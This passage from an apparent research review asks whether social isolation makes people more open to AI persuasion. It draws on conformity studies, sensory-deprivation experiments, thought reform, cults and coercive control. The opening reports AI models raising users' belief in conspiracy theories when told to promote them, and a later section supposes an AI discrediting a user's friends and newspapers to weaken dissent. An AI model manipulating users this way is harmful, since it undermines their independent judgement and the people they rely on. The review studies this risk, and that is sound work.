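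In ordinary life, the friend might never hear about the belief. Participants in the fourth experiment wrote mock social media posts before and after talking to one of four newer models. When told to promote the theories, GPT-5.2 mostly refused and reduced belief by 14 points. The other three, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, raised belief by 16 to 23 points, but raised the share of people who would publicly post in favour of the theory by at most 9 percentage points. Costello and colleagues see this as good for public debate, since fewer falsehoods would spread. But it may be worse for the person who now holds the belief, because friends can't dispute a belief they haven't heard about.

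Corrections outside a laboratory may also arrive weeks later. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that opposing messages cancelled out when people received them together, but not when they were separated by days or weeks. Most people then gave more weight to the latest message, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who thought carefully about the first message were more likely to keep the opinion they had formed.

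A delay therefore doesn't always weaken an opposing argument. If most of the AI's effect disappears within months, as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, a late correction has less to undo, and it benefits from being recent. But it comes too late if the person has already voted, invested or handed over a password, or has thought the AI's argument through and adopted it. Owen faces a further difficulty because he takes his doubts back to the AI each time, so the last argument he hears is the AI's, whatever he has read in between.

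### Company that gives no reasons

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, isolated the other function of a dissenting voice, which is to show that disagreement is possible. He put a college student in a room with actors posing as fellow participants. Everyone said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The right answer was obvious, but on 12 of the 18 rounds the actors all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 students tested this way went along with the group 36.8% of the time. Asch then varied the makeup of the group.

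| Other people in the room | Student's wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No group pressure | under 1% |
| One person who is wrong | 3.6% |
| Two people who are wrong | 13.6% |
| Three people who are wrong | 31.8% |
| Six to eight people, all wrong | 36.8% |
| A wrong majority and one partner who is right | about a quarter of the rate against a unanimous group |
| A wrong majority and one dissenter who is less wrong than they are | about two-thirds of the rate against a unanimous group |
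| A wrong majority and one dissenter who is even more wrong | 9% |

A single partner removed about three-quarters of the group's influence without offering any argument. In the last row, the dissenter's answers were worse than the majority's and gave students no useful information about the lines, yet the students' errors still dropped to 9%. The break in unanimity seems to have helped students say what they saw.

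Macmillan's *Conformity*, a textbook chapter, summarises experiments by Vernon Allen and John Levine in which conformity fell even when the dissenter wore thick glasses and complained of not being able to see the lines. On factual questions, a dissenter who gave a different wrong answer from the group also reduced conformity, but on matters of opinion people needed a dissenter who shared their own view, a limit that matters for political persuasion.

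The finding that a unanimous group sways people's answers has replicated well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the basic experiment with 210 people in Bern and found 33% wrong answers, or 25% when they paid people for correct ones. On political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power, 38% of answers conformed to the group's. They did not test what happens when one person in the group dissents. *Rethinking conformity and imitation* puts the benefit of a dissenter even higher than Asch's 1955 article does, reporting that people disagreed with the majority 95% of the time when the rest of the group was not unanimous. It also stresses that people disagreed about two-thirds of the time when they had no ally.

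Stanley Milgram found a similar effect on behaviour. In Milgram (1963), an experimenter ordered each participant to give another person what appeared to be electric shocks, rising in 30 steps from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake and the victim was an actor. In the standard version, 26 of 40 participants continued to 450 volts. Milgram (1965), in *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure*, added two more actors who worked alongside the participant and refused to go on partway through, and only 4 of 40 participants continued to the end. The two defiant companions reduced obedience more than seating the participant in the same room as the victim did, a variant that lowered full obedience to 40%, according to Scientific American.

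A later test found that one dissenter isn't always enough to stop people from obeying. In *Replicating Milgram* (2009), the psychologist Jerry Burger had one actor refuse early in the session, and stopped every session soon after 150 volts for ethical reasons. He found that 63% of participants who saw the refusal were willing to go past 150 volts, compared with 70% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Perhaps two dissenters are much more effective than one, or perhaps a refusal has more influence once the victim has begun to protest loudly.

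Asch's experiments are also only loosely comparable to AI persuasion. His students resisted a lone opponent almost completely, with 3.6% errors. A chatbot is a lone opponent too, and one that merely asserted that two unequal lines matched would probably persuade hardly anyone. Its users also type in private, while Asch's students answered in front of others. Asch's interviews suggest that many of those who gave in still doubted the majority, so having a partner may have changed what people were willing to say more than what they believed.

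But a user can't check a claim about inheritance tax by looking at it, and the AI gives dozens of reasons, whereas Asch's actors gave none. A dissenting companion might help here by keeping the user doubtful until they find a counterargument. None of these experiments tests that, but a trial could give some participants a companion who says only "I'm not convinced" and others a companion who explains why.

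### Weak and distrusted opponents

A well-timed objection can still fail if it is weak. In Chong and Druckman's 2007 experiments, the strength of a frame mattered more than how often people encountered it, and a weak frame set against a strong one could backfire. Nadia's friend may therefore do little good by repeating that the AI's argument is nonsense, and she may even make the AI look better if her only objection is weak.

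The strength of a rebuttal also depends on how much the AI has said that can be refuted. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to promote the theories using only accurate claims. Its effect fell to 4.6 points, but some of the remaining effect came from true facts that it had selected or stripped of context to suggest a false conclusion. A friend who checked each statement would find most of them correct, so to answer the AI she would have to know what it had left out.

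An opposing case may become weaker when an AI relays it to the user. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed texts along chains of 100 AI agents, each instructed to share the important parts with the next. When a text contained competing viewpoints, the strong arguments survived, while weaker but valid ones disappeared. In a test with a news article about library renovations, only about a third of the details survived, with most of the loss in the first 20 steps. Percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt tended to disappear, while names and places remained. Human readers found the relayed texts more credible but less balanced. This is an extreme case, since few opinions pass through 20 agents before anyone reads them. But someone who asks a chatbot what the critics say also relies on an AI summary, without a critic present to object to it.

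Distrust also weakens an opposing voice. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, AI more easily swayed people who trusted it more, in either direction. A correction from a second AI might therefore work best on the people most open to the first one's claims, and less well on someone who trusts only one chatbot. Corrections from a chatbot the user is attached to could have a different effect.

If a one-sentence warning about an AI's motives can halve its influence, the AI might be able to use similar warnings against its opponents. It could tell Nadia that her friend is only repeating what her party says, or that newspapers oppose abolition because their owners benefit from the tax. Nadia has known her friend for years and can judge her motives, but Owen may know very little about the people the AI describes. The experiments on warnings did not test an AI that used them this way.

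Distrust may weaken a dissenter's arguments more than it weakens the support people get from not being alone in disagreeing. The participant with thick glasses was useless as a judge of lines but still reduced conformity. Nadia might reject every argument her friend makes about tax and still find it easier to doubt the AI because her friend doubts it too.

### Adding a voice for minutes and losing one for months

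Except for one variation by Asch, all these experiments compare people who hear no added opposing argument or dissenter with people who hear one for a few minutes. To apply them to Owen, we would have to assume that losing a source for months has the opposite effect of gaining one briefly. There are reasons to think the experiments understate the effect of isolation, and also reasons to think they overstate it.

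Experiments could understate how much other sources reduce an AI's persuasive power, because participants already have some. In the weighted average from the previous section, with equal weights and neutral sources, an AI contributes 15 points when it is the listener's only source, 6 when she has three others and 5 when she has four. An experiment that gives a fourth source to somebody who has three would therefore reduce the AI's contribution by only 1 point, while taking away all four would raise it by 10. Months of isolation could also change the listener, who might come to trust the AI more or lose practice at arguing back, and an hour-long experiment would not detect this.

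The experiments could overstate the effect of a dissenting companion because the researchers made sure that the opposing voice spoke, kept to the subject and disagreed. Friends do this less reliably. If a user, Nadia, has friends who never mention inheritance tax, losing touch with them would not deprive her of an opposing voice on that subject. And if her friends mostly agree with the AI, losing them could reduce the net change in her views even as the AI's own contribution grew.

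The exception is a variation in which Asch's students lost their partner partway through. In one version, the partner answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority. While he answered correctly, 18 of 27 students made no errors. After he switched, they gave in about as often as students who had never had a partner, so resisting the group earlier had not strengthened them. In another version, the partner left the room for an appointment with the dean. Errors also rose after he left, but by less, so some of his effect remained. A person who loses touch with a sceptical friend but remembers that the friend disagreed may be in a similar position. Asch followed his students only to the end of the session, so he could not tell how long the effect would have lasted.

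## Persuasion experiments on people kept in isolation

In the 1950s and 1960s, psychologists tested persuasion by shutting volunteers alone in dark or featureless rooms for two hours to several days and playing them propaganda.

These experiments grew out of reports from the Korean War that American prisoners had collaborated with their Chinese captors and, in a few cases, seemed to have adopted their beliefs. *Efectos conductuales y fisiológicos de la privación senso-perceptiva prolongada* (Zubek, 1972), a Spanish-language review of the research, traces the first of them to 1951. Donald Hebb's group at McGill University in Montreal wanted to understand "brainwashing" and why attention lapses during monotonous work such as watching a radar screen.

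Hebb's group paid students to lie on a cot for as long as they were willing. The students wore cardboard cuffs over their hands and frosted goggles that let in light but no shapes, and they heard only a fan. Many had vivid visions and trouble concentrating. Other laboratories later failed to reproduce some of the most dramatic effects, such as walls seeming to bend when a student left isolation.

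In the McGill persuasion experiment, students heard nine recorded lectures arguing for ghosts, poltergeists and extrasensory perception, and could then ask to hear them again. Nine of the 14 confined students did, compared with 2 of the 17 controls, even though the controls earned extra money for listening again. Both groups came to believe more in psychic phenomena, but the confined students' beliefs shifted further. According to Zubek, the effect was still present two weeks later.

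Boredom may explain the requests for repeats, since confined students in another McGill experiment also asked for dull recordings such as stock market reports and sermons for children. It doesn't explain the larger shift in belief as well. But the groups were small, and most of the students knew little about the evidence for or against psychic phenomena, so they started with few objections.

### Four days in an Army cubicle

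Myers, Murphy and colleagues ran a much larger programme for the US Army, described in *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation* (1966). Of 551 soldiers who had just finished training, 401 volunteered. The researchers randomly chose 176 of these to spend four days alone in dark, soundproof cubicles measuring 7 by 9 feet, each with a foam bed, a chemical toilet and liquid food. An equal number lived almost normally on the base, with light duties and access to a library and a theatre.

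After about three days, 39 isolated men and 40 controls took a version of Asch's conformity test that worked in the dark. Each man heard what he believed were other soldiers' answers, then said which of three series of tones matched a fourth. The voices were recordings, and on 6 of the 18 problems they agreed on a wrong answer. The men went along with the wrong answer about 30% of the time, and isolation made no significant difference overall.

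In the propaganda experiment, 45 isolated men and 64 controls could listen to a three-minute recording about Turkey as often as they liked for 75 minutes. The recording was factual but one-sided, and it opposed each man's earlier opinion of Turks. About 58% of the isolated men asked for more replays than the median, compared with 39% of controls, but the isolated men's attitudes did not shift more than the controls' did.

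In a third experiment, the researchers disguised the persuasion as a memory task. The men repeated word pairs that always matched "Greeks" with a pleasant word and "Armenians" with an unpleasant one, or the reverse. They then rated both nationalities, and their score was how far the two ratings differed in the intended direction. Among the 83 men who did not guess the purpose, the isolated men averaged 2.7 and the controls 0.5, a statistically significant difference.

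The table divides the men in each experiment by their score on the Army's intelligence test. Even the lower scorers were above the Army's average, because the researchers recruited from about the top 40%.

| Measure | Isolated, higher scorers | Isolated, lower scorers | Controls, higher scorers | Controls, lower scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who conformed more than the median | 36% | 82% | 46% | 43% |
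| Attitude change after propaganda | 1.8 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Word-pairing score, among men who did not guess the purpose | 1.6 | 3.7 | 1.2 | −0.2 |

In the conformity and word-pairing experiments, isolation seems to have made the lower scorers easier to influence and had little effect on the higher scorers. In the propaganda experiment, however, the lower scorers changed their views about as much as the controls, while the higher scorers changed theirs less than half as much, so isolation may have made the higher scorers harder to persuade.

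Myers and colleagues suggest that isolation gives a message more impact but can also provoke resistance in people who notice that somebody is trying to manipulate them. More intelligent men might notice sooner. The word-pairing results fit this account, because isolated men who guessed the purpose were less affected than isolated men who did not. Controls who guessed it showed no such resistance.

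The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The conformity percentages cover only the 49 men who had made mistakes on similar problems before isolation, or about a dozen men per column. The propaganda figures are simple averages of published subgroup results, and the difference by intelligence among the isolated men was not statistically significant. The word-pairing effect was clearer, but isolated men and controls no longer differed when the researchers retested them after isolation. Myers and colleagues list "increased susceptibility to influence" among the effects of four days' isolation, which is too broad a conclusion to draw from two experiments with no overall effect and one with a temporary effect.

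Early departures may also have biased the comparison with the controls. Of the 176 men who entered the cubicles, 65 (37%) asked to leave before the four days were up. The researchers argue that this led them to underestimate the effect of isolation, because the men who left had found it most stressful. But those men also scored lower on a personality measure of deference, so the men who stayed may have been more compliant than the controls from the start. That would make isolation look more powerful than it was.

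### Suedfeld's two-sided message

In *Conceptual and Environmental Complexity as Factors in Attitude Change*, Suedfeld (1963) suspected that the Army's propaganda had failed partly because the soldiers saw through it and partly because many already held strong views. For his own experiment at Princeton, he chose 60 students from another university who were neutral about Turks and told them he was studying memory.

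Half of the students spent 22 to 24 hours lying in a dark, quiet chamber. The other half spent the time in Princeton, mostly in the university library and, overnight, in the laboratory's basement. Everybody then lay in a dark chamber and heard the same recording, which gave a strong argument in favour of Turks followed by a slightly weaker argument against them. A listener who weighed both arguments fairly should have changed their opinion little or become slightly more favourable to Turks.

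Attitude scores could range from 3 to 21. Confined students moved 2.5 points in favour of Turks on average, while the controls moved 0.33, which is indistinguishable from zero. Suedfeld also sorted the students by how they handled conflicting information, into "concrete" thinkers, who tend to settle on one view of a question, and "abstract" thinkers, who can combine several.

| Thinking style | Change when confined | Change when not confined | Difference |
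|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 4.2 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Intermediate | 2.3 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Abstract | 1.0 | −0.7 | 1.7 |
| All students | 2.5 | 0.33 | 2.2 |

With only ten students in each cell, the differences in the last column are too similar to show that confinement affected one style of thinker more than the other. Suedfeld emphasises that confined concrete thinkers moved much more than confined abstract thinkers, but concrete thinkers also moved more in the control group.

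Overall, only the confined students moved clearly towards the first argument, although both groups heard the reply and remembered about 42 of the recording's 72 ideas. Isolation may therefore both cut people off from counter-arguments and make them worse at using the ones they get. Owen could ask a second chatbot for the case against abolishing inheritance tax, understand it, remember it and still side with the first AI.

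Suedfeld's explanation is that people deprived of stimulation process information more simply, accepting one side whole instead of weighing it against the other. He expected them to choose the side they heard first. In the weighted-average model, this would mean that confinement changed the weights, because everyone started near neutral and heard the same two claims.

Another explanation is that confinement made both arguments more persuasive. Suppose the first argument normally moves people 5 points and the reply reverses 4 of them, for a net change of 1. If confinement doubled both effects, the net change would be 2, even though the reply still cancelled four-fifths of the first argument's effect. The control group's average is imprecise (95% confidence interval roughly −0.9 to 1.6). If the true average were near the top of that range, confinement could produce the result by strengthening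 both arguments by only about 60%.

To separate these explanations, Suedfeld would have needed confined and unconfined groups that heard only the favourable argument, so that he could calculate how much the reply reduced that argument's effect in each setting. He also always put the stronger argument first, so the experiment can't show whether confined people favour the stronger argument or the first one. And he counted remembered ideas across the whole recording, so the confined students may have remembered more of one side than the other without the count showing it.

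### Other attempts

One earlier experiment had better comparison groups. As Suedfeld describes it, Gibby and Adams (1961) kept psychiatric patients in darkness and silence for four hours, then played them a 14-minute message suggesting that they were more likeable and worthwhile than they believed. These patients' opinions of themselves improved more than those of patients who only heard the message, only went through the confinement, or did neither. Comparing the four groups shows how much confinement added to the message's effect, apart from any effect of confinement alone. But the patients had good reason to welcome this message, so the result may not apply to unwelcome ones.

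McCloskey (1965), in *Susceptibility to Persuasion Under Conditions of Sensory Deprivation*, found no evidence that isolation made students easier to persuade. Twenty students at Loyola University in Chicago each lay on a cot for two hours, wearing goggles, padded earphones and cardboard tubes on their arms and legs. During that time they twice heard a five-minute attack on the Democratic Party. Their attitudes to the party did not change significantly, but attitudes did change significantly among 21 students who heard the attack while doing coursework with soft music in the background.

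This doesn't establish that deprivation protected the first group, because McCloskey tested each group's change separately and not the difference between the groups. Two hours is also very short. But his explanation is similar to the Army researchers' account of resistance. The deprived students were uncomfortable, the attack was blatantly biased, and the recorded voice belonged to the man who had isolated them, so they may have resented him too much to listen.

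In his review, Zubek nevertheless concludes that sensory deprivation can markedly increase suggestibility. He cites the McGill and Army work, Suedfeld's thesis, and two follow-ups that Suedfeld published, one in 1964 and one with Jack Vernon in 1966. Zubek makes the evidence look more consistent than it is, because he counts the Army's experiments on attitudes to Turks as confirmation, although the isolated soldiers' attitudes changed no more than the controls' did, and gives little attention to studies shorter than a day, such as McCloskey's. He acknowledges that researchers knew little about how long the effect lasts or whether it depends on age, sex or the length of confinement.

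### From a dark room to a chatbot

In the Army and Princeton experiments, both the isolated subjects and the controls heard the message with nobody there to dispute it. The controls had company or library books beforehand, but these presumably had little to do with Turks, and both groups rated their attitudes soon after the message. Any difference between the groups must therefore have come from what isolation had done to the listeners, not from the lack of anyone to contradict the persuader. In ordinary life, a person like Owen could have fewer people to contradict the AI and also be less able to use a contradiction when someone offers one.

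But isolation in these experiments included darkness, silence, lack of movement and confinement in a small space, as well as solitude. Owen has daylight, films, the internet and a chatbot that answers within seconds. If the lack of stimulation caused the effects, he may not experience them at all.

In 1969, Zubek and his colleagues ran a week-long experiment at the University of Manitoba that separated the effects of solitude, confinement and loss of stimulation. One group lived in a small chamber with pictures, books, radio, television and visitors. Another lived in the same chamber without visitors, and had recorded music and hundreds of stereoscopic slides instead of radio and television. The researchers compared these two groups with people who lived normally and people who had spent a week without meaningful sights or sounds. The last group's problems with thinking came almost entirely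 from the loss of stimulation rather than from solitude or confinement. In another Manitoba experiment, regular physical exercise prevented most of the mental impairment, even though the participants were still deprived of stimulation.

These findings count against applying Suedfeld's result to chatbot users. If the confined students failed to weigh the reply because deprivation had impaired their thinking, a person who is merely alone should weigh it normally. But people could also lose practice at arguing back, however much stimulation they have, and a week may be too short for that to happen.

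The participants were also a narrow group. The Army and Loyola experiments used only young men, while many of the people most likely to be isolated are older adults. The participants had agreed to take part and knew roughly when the isolation would end, and most had no strong feelings about the topic. Suedfeld thought that a day in a dark chamber was unlikely to change strong attitudes on subjects that mattered to people.

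Some participants may have behaved as they thought the researchers wanted. Myers and colleagues checked this for the general effects of isolation by asking 120 other soldiers, who spent only half an hour in the cubicles, to predict what four days there would be like. Their predictions were correct in only 5 of 23 areas, so a wish to please probably doesn't explain the isolated men's specific complaints. The check did not cover persuasion, and Suedfeld didn't ask his students whether they had guessed his purpose, to avoid arousing suspicion.

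Isolated people's greater wish to listen could carry over to Owen in a weaker form. Isolated soldiers asked to hear even a message that contradicted them. In US Navy experiments that Zubek describes, isolated sailors listened to stock market reports for longer as a week went on, while controls listened for less. Owen is not starved of sounds, but he may be short of conversation, and if that makes him talk to the AI for longer, it will have more chances to persuade him. A trial that fixes the length of the conversation would not detect this effect. The same wish to listen might also make him more willing to hear someone argue against the AI, if such a person were available.

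Resistance to obvious manipulation may carry over too, since it doesn't clearly depend on darkness. It fits Orchinik and Rand's finding that a warning about an AI's motives roughly halves the AI's persuasive effect. But the soldiers and students had reason to resent the people who shut them in, whereas Owen chose his chatbot and may like it.

The most important open question from this work is whether solitude alone makes people worse at using counter-arguments. The Manitoba researchers had suitable groups for testing this, including one with plenty to look at and listen to but no visitors. Zubek reports how well those people could think, but not whether they were easier to persuade.

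## Control of outside contact in cults, prison camps and abusive relationships

Volunteers in the confinement experiments could ask to go home, and the researchers had nothing to gain from changing the volunteers' views of Turks. Prison interrogators, some religious groups and abusive partners have controlled people's contact with others for months or years to change what they believed or did. These cases are closer to Owen's than the experiments are in one respect, because the persuader is also the person's main company, but they are far more extreme in most other respects.

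### Who studied it, and how

In 1954, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton planned a brief stop in Hong Kong on his way home to the United States, but he stayed for 17 months, after meeting people there who had been through "thought reform", the Chinese Communist Party's programme of confession and re-education. *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (Lifton, 1961) describes 25 Western civilians, many of them only days out of a Chinese prison, and 15 Chinese intellectuals. Lifton spent about 15 to 20 hours with each Westerner.

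The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed American prisoners of war as they returned from Korea in 1953. For *Coercive Persuasion* (1961), Schein, Schneier and Barker studied 15 Americans who had experienced the full force of thought reform in Chinese prisons. They sought out people who had either clearly changed or successfully resisted, so this sample can't show how often thought reform worked.

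Biderman (1957), in *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions*, sorted the methods that Chinese captors used on US Air Force men into eight types. The first two are isolation and "monopolization of perception". The others are exhaustion, threats, occasional indulgences, displays of total power and knowledge, degradation, and the enforcement of trivial demands. Biderman's account of each method's effects on prisoners is his own judgement, not a measurement.

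Evan Stark, a sociologist and forensic social worker, described a similar pattern in private homes. His book *Coercive Control* (2007) draws on his long experience with abused women, including court cases where he was an expert witness. Stark argued that physical violence is often only part of the abuse. The partner also intimidates the woman, isolates her, and makes rules about her money, clothes, phone calls and housework.

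For cults, Baron (2001), in *Arousal, Capacity, and Intense Indoctrination*, combined the prison literature with informal conversations with about 40 former members.

These researchers relied mostly on people who had got out and were willing to talk. Such people can describe the process in detail, but they can't show what would have happened without one part of it.

### How contact ends

Lifton calls the control of communication "milieu control" and considers it the basis of everything else in thought reform. Milieu control covers what people see, hear, read and write, and eventually what they let themselves think. In his account, people test what they are told by combining outside information with private reflection. Milieu control takes away the outside information and leaves little room to reflect. Lifton says this control is never complete, because some outside information always gets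 in.

In the Chinese prisons that Schein describes in *Brainwashing* (1960), Western civilians could not send or receive letters, and the only newspapers were Communist. The authorities forbade close friendships between prisoners unless the friendships served the purpose of reform.

The camps for prisoners of war in Korea held far more people, so the Chinese tried to weaken the prisoners' ties to one another. They moved the officers out, then the sergeants and corporals. They banned any activity they had not organised, including religious services, and recruited informers. They delivered a letter only if it was harmless or contained bad news, and told men who asked about their mail that none had come, which implied that their families had forgotten them.

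A prisoner could therefore be surrounded by other Americans and still have nobody he dared confide in, so a count of his contacts would not have revealed his isolation. Schein thinks the men's judgement suffered because they had no one to tell them honestly that they were about to make a mistake. Many whose beliefs had not necessarily changed signed a peace petition or made a broadcast without realising how the Chinese would use it or how it would look at home.

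Cults usually begin by giving newcomers more company. In Baron's account, members shower the newcomer with attention and praise, invite them to meals and lectures, and then take them to a secluded weekend retreat. The newcomer goes willingly, and contact with friends and family drops at first simply because the newcomer is away. Stark describes abusive partners who take the car keys, check the phone, or make such scenes in front of visitors that friends stop coming.

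### Alone, or in unanimous company

Soviet and Chinese interrogators handled isolation differently. According to Schein, the Soviet police traditionally denied a prisoner all social contact until he confessed, often before a public trial. Baron adds that when two Soviet prisoners passed in a corridor, each had to turn and face the wall. The Chinese aimed to convert the prisoner, and put him in a cell with several others who had already made progress in their own reform.

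The cell mates' own advancement depended on the prisoner's. They abused him day and night for weeks or months, and sometimes fed him because his hands were manacled behind his back. They believed he was guilty and would accept only a sincere confession. Over time he came to see them as honestly trying to improve themselves, felt guilty for hating them, and tried to see himself as they did. When he started to confess, they became friendly.

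Schein considers this group cell crucial. Many Western prisoners never entered one, because the authorities kept them in solitary confinement or with other "reactionaries" they could not speak to. He concludes that genuine change required both an effective group cell and some predisposition in the prisoner.

That comparison isn't a fair test of the cell, because the authorities chose which prisoners were worth reforming, and nearly all the successful cases came from one prison in Peking with unusually skilled and motivated staff. Schein also writes that several people who agree are "virtually impossible to resist psychologically", citing Asch, but Asch's students gave the right answer about two-thirds of the time. Still, the contrast suggests that removing a person's sources does less to change their beliefs than replacing those sources with several people who all agree. Owen has lost his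 other sources, but he has only one AI, with no group of people backing it up.

### Discrediting outsiders

A person who can still receive outside information may have learned to reject it. Lifton found that thought reform taught participants to divide the world into "the people" and "reactionaries", and to trace their own faults to outside influences. The guiltier they felt, the more they denounced those influences. Stock phrases were also used to cut off discussion. Someone who wanted to weigh both sides of a political question, for example, was said to be showing a "bourgeois mentality".

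Discrediting outsiders works like a permanent version of Zaller's cues, leading people to reject whatever they hear from anyone except the controller. Baron lists portraying outsiders as evil or misguided among the common features of intense indoctrination, and says that a fully committed member explains away whatever critics say. If he is right, restoring a person's outside contacts would not restore those contacts' influence, at least not immediately.

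The cell mates were most effective when their criticisms were partly true. They pointed out to priests that most missions employed Chinese people as cooks and houseboys, and to other Westerners that they had socialised mainly in embassy circles. Some prisoners recognised real prejudices in themselves.

In the Korean prison camps, lecturers told American soldiers that very few of them owned their own cars. The soldiers knew this was false from their lives before capture, even though their mail had been cut off. Schein thinks such blunders ruined whatever appeal the lectures might have had.

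### Comfort and judgement from the same source

Farber, Harlow and West (1957), in *Brainwashing, Conditioning, and DDD (Debility, Dependency, and Dread)*, tried to explain why some captured airmen made false confessions. They proposed that hunger, exhaustion and disease weakened the prisoner, that he depended on his captors for everything, and that he lived in chronic fear. These conditions alone did not produce a confession; the captors obtained one by easing his misery when he did something they wanted.

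The relief was brief and unpredictable. Farber and colleagues argue from animal and human learning experiments that unpredictable rewards produce especially persistent behaviour. They also argue that such rewards kept the prisoner hoping, which mattered because a man who had given up completely was of no use to his captors.

Isolation increased the dependence because it made any conversation valuable. After weeks alone, even an interrogation or a stream of threats could be partly rewarding because it was human contact. The isolated soldiers who kept replaying a recording about Turkey may have felt a mild version of this.

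Farber and colleagues argue that the need for company matters, citing Lifton's observation that many of the prisoners who resisted most aggressively had antisocial tendencies. These men may have cared less about being on good terms with anybody. If so, loneliness could matter more than isolation, and Owen would be at less risk if he is content by himself. But the prisoners may have resisted for other reasons, such as a dislike of authority.

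The captors also decided what counted as the truth about the prisoner. In Schein's account, the authorities assumed guilt from the start, refused to say what the crime was, and rejected one confession after another until they judged one sincere. A prisoner might rewrite his confession half a dozen times or more. He had no friend, lawyer or newspaper to check their verdict against, so their approval became the only sign that he was making progress.

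Baron proposes that fatigue, fear and poor food also use up a person's attention, so they scrutinize ordinary social pressure less. If so, tiredness would weaken resistance independently of isolation. An isolated person who slept well might resist better than an exhausted one with many friends, and a study that measured only isolation would miss the difference.

### The cost of leaving

A prisoner couldn't leave, and his captors told him he might never go home. Cult members can usually leave, but they may already have given away their possessions, abandoned a career, recruited friends and broken with their families. Richard Ofshe and Margaret Singer, in *Attacks on Peripheral vs Central Elements of Self*, add that members watch one another and report to the organisation, which can then reward or punish them. They argue that these arrangements can turn a person into a "deployable agent", someone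 who carries out the group's wishes without direct supervision.

Losing contact with friends and family makes it harder to leave. The person has nobody to stay with or borrow money from, and nobody to tell them that leaving is reasonable.

Leaving can be deadly for abused women. In *Risk Factors for Femicide in Abusive Relationships* (2003), Jacquelyn Campbell and colleagues compared 220 women killed by a partner or former partner with 343 abused women who had survived. They estimated that a woman's risk of being killed was about nine times as high if her partner was highly controlling and the couple had separated after living together.

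### How questionnaires measure isolation

Psychologists measure this pattern with questionnaires. Richard Tolman's Psychological Maltreatment of Women Inventory (1989), one of the most widely used, asks how often a partner interfered with the woman's relationships with relatives, tried to keep her from seeing friends, or monitored her time. These items belong to a "dominance-isolation" subscale, which also covers topics such as control of money. Campbell's Danger Assessment, which estimates a woman's risk of being killed, has a single question on whether the partner controls her daily life, covering friends, family, money and use of the car.

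Combining the items makes sense for finding women in danger, because a partner who does one of these things often does the others. But the score can't show the effect of isolation alone, because a woman who sees her sister every week but has no money of her own could score the same as one who has money but sees nobody.

The meta-analysis *The Trauma and Mental Health Impacts of Coercive Control* (Lohmann et al., 2024) found that coercive control had an average correlation of about 0.3 with post-traumatic stress and slightly less with depression. These correlations are moderate and can't separate the effects of control from those of the violence that often accompanies it.

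Distress and danger are good reasons to measure coercive control, but they don't show that a woman's beliefs have changed. She may obey all of her partner's rules while privately thinking he is wrong. To learn whether isolation made him more persuasive, researchers would also have to ask whether she had come to accept what he says about her, her friends or the outside world. They would then have to compare women who faced similar threats but had different amounts of outside contact.

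### How many people changed, joined or stayed

The prison camps were far more successful at changing prisoners' behaviour than their beliefs. Farber and colleagues cite one researcher who judged that 15% of captured American soldiers cooperated unduly with the enemy. Schein reports estimates ranging from 10% to 70%, depending on what counts as collaboration, and considers such figures close to meaningless. According to *On 'modified human agents'*, a history of the neuroscientist John Lilly's work, 36 American airmen publicly confessed to germ warfare. Of the several thousand United Nations prisoners, 21 Americans and one Briton refused to go home. Farber and colleagues doubt that all 21 Americans were true converts.

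Schein guesses that no more than about 50 of the several hundred Western civilians arrested in China went through the complete process. Few of those left China still professing Communist views. Several later wondered how they could have believed what they had said in prison, several wavered, and several continued to think they had been guilty.

Schein expected beliefs to last if people at home supported them. In the first group, the threats, hunger and sleeplessness ended at the same time as the isolation, so we can't tell from these cases whether the persuasion was undone by the return of other sources or by the end of those other pressures.

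Better figures exist for religious recruitment, because researchers could count the people who came and didn't join. In *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), the sociologist Eileen Barker followed about 1,000 people who attended residential workshops held in the London area in 1979 by the Unification Church, a religious movement founded in Korea. In *Psychological Induction into the Large Group* (1980), the psychiatrist Marc Galanter studied 104 people who started a sequence of the church's workshops in the United States.

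| People exposed | Number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Western civilians imprisoned in China | Several hundred | Perhaps 50 received full thought reform, and few of them left as converts |
| United Nations prisoners of war in Korea | Several thousand | 22 refused to go home |
| Barker's workshop guests | About 1,000 | About 8% joined for more than a week, and under 4% were members two years later |
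| Galanter's workshop guests | 104 | About 70% left after the first two days, and 9 people joined |

By Barker's figures, about nine in ten guests did not join, and more than half of those who did had left within two years. But hardly any of these guests would have joined the church without contact with it, so the effect of recruitment could be close to the full 8%. That is a large effect for a few days of persuasion if joining means giving up one's job and home.

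An overall rate also doesn't show whether isolated guests were easier to recruit, and it can be low even if isolation played a strong role. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 guests had few ties outside the church, and that 80 guests joined, including 40 of those 100. The overall rate would be 8%, but 40% of the isolated guests would have joined, compared with about 4% of the others.

Galanter compared people who joined the church with those who stayed for much of its programme and then left. Both groups felt close to the members and accepted much of what the church taught, but the joiners reported weaker ties to people outside it. This fits the idea that friends at home counteract the church's influence even after a person has started to believe. Only nine people joined, though, and people with few friends may join for the company rather than because nobody contradicts the teaching.

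John Lofland and the sociologist Rodney Stark had reached a similar view in *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965), after observing a small group of early American members of the same church. They concluded that people converted when they formed close bonds inside the group and their outside bonds were weak or did not get in the way. Many converts had recently moved to the San Francisco area, so the relatives and friends who might have objected lived far away and often didn't know what was happening.

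The converts in those cases already had few people around them who might dispute the group's views when they joined, and the group became their social life. Nobody had cut them off from outsiders. Owen's position is much closer to theirs than to a prisoner's.

### The dispute over "brainwashing"

From the 1970s, parents, former members and some psychologists argued that cults used thought reform to take away recruits' free choice. Most sociologists of religion disagreed, citing the low joining rates and the many members who left without help. They also argued that many converts had already been looking for a new religion. Barker added that the guests who seemed most vulnerable were not especially likely to join, which counts against the idea that cults simply recruit the weak and lonely.

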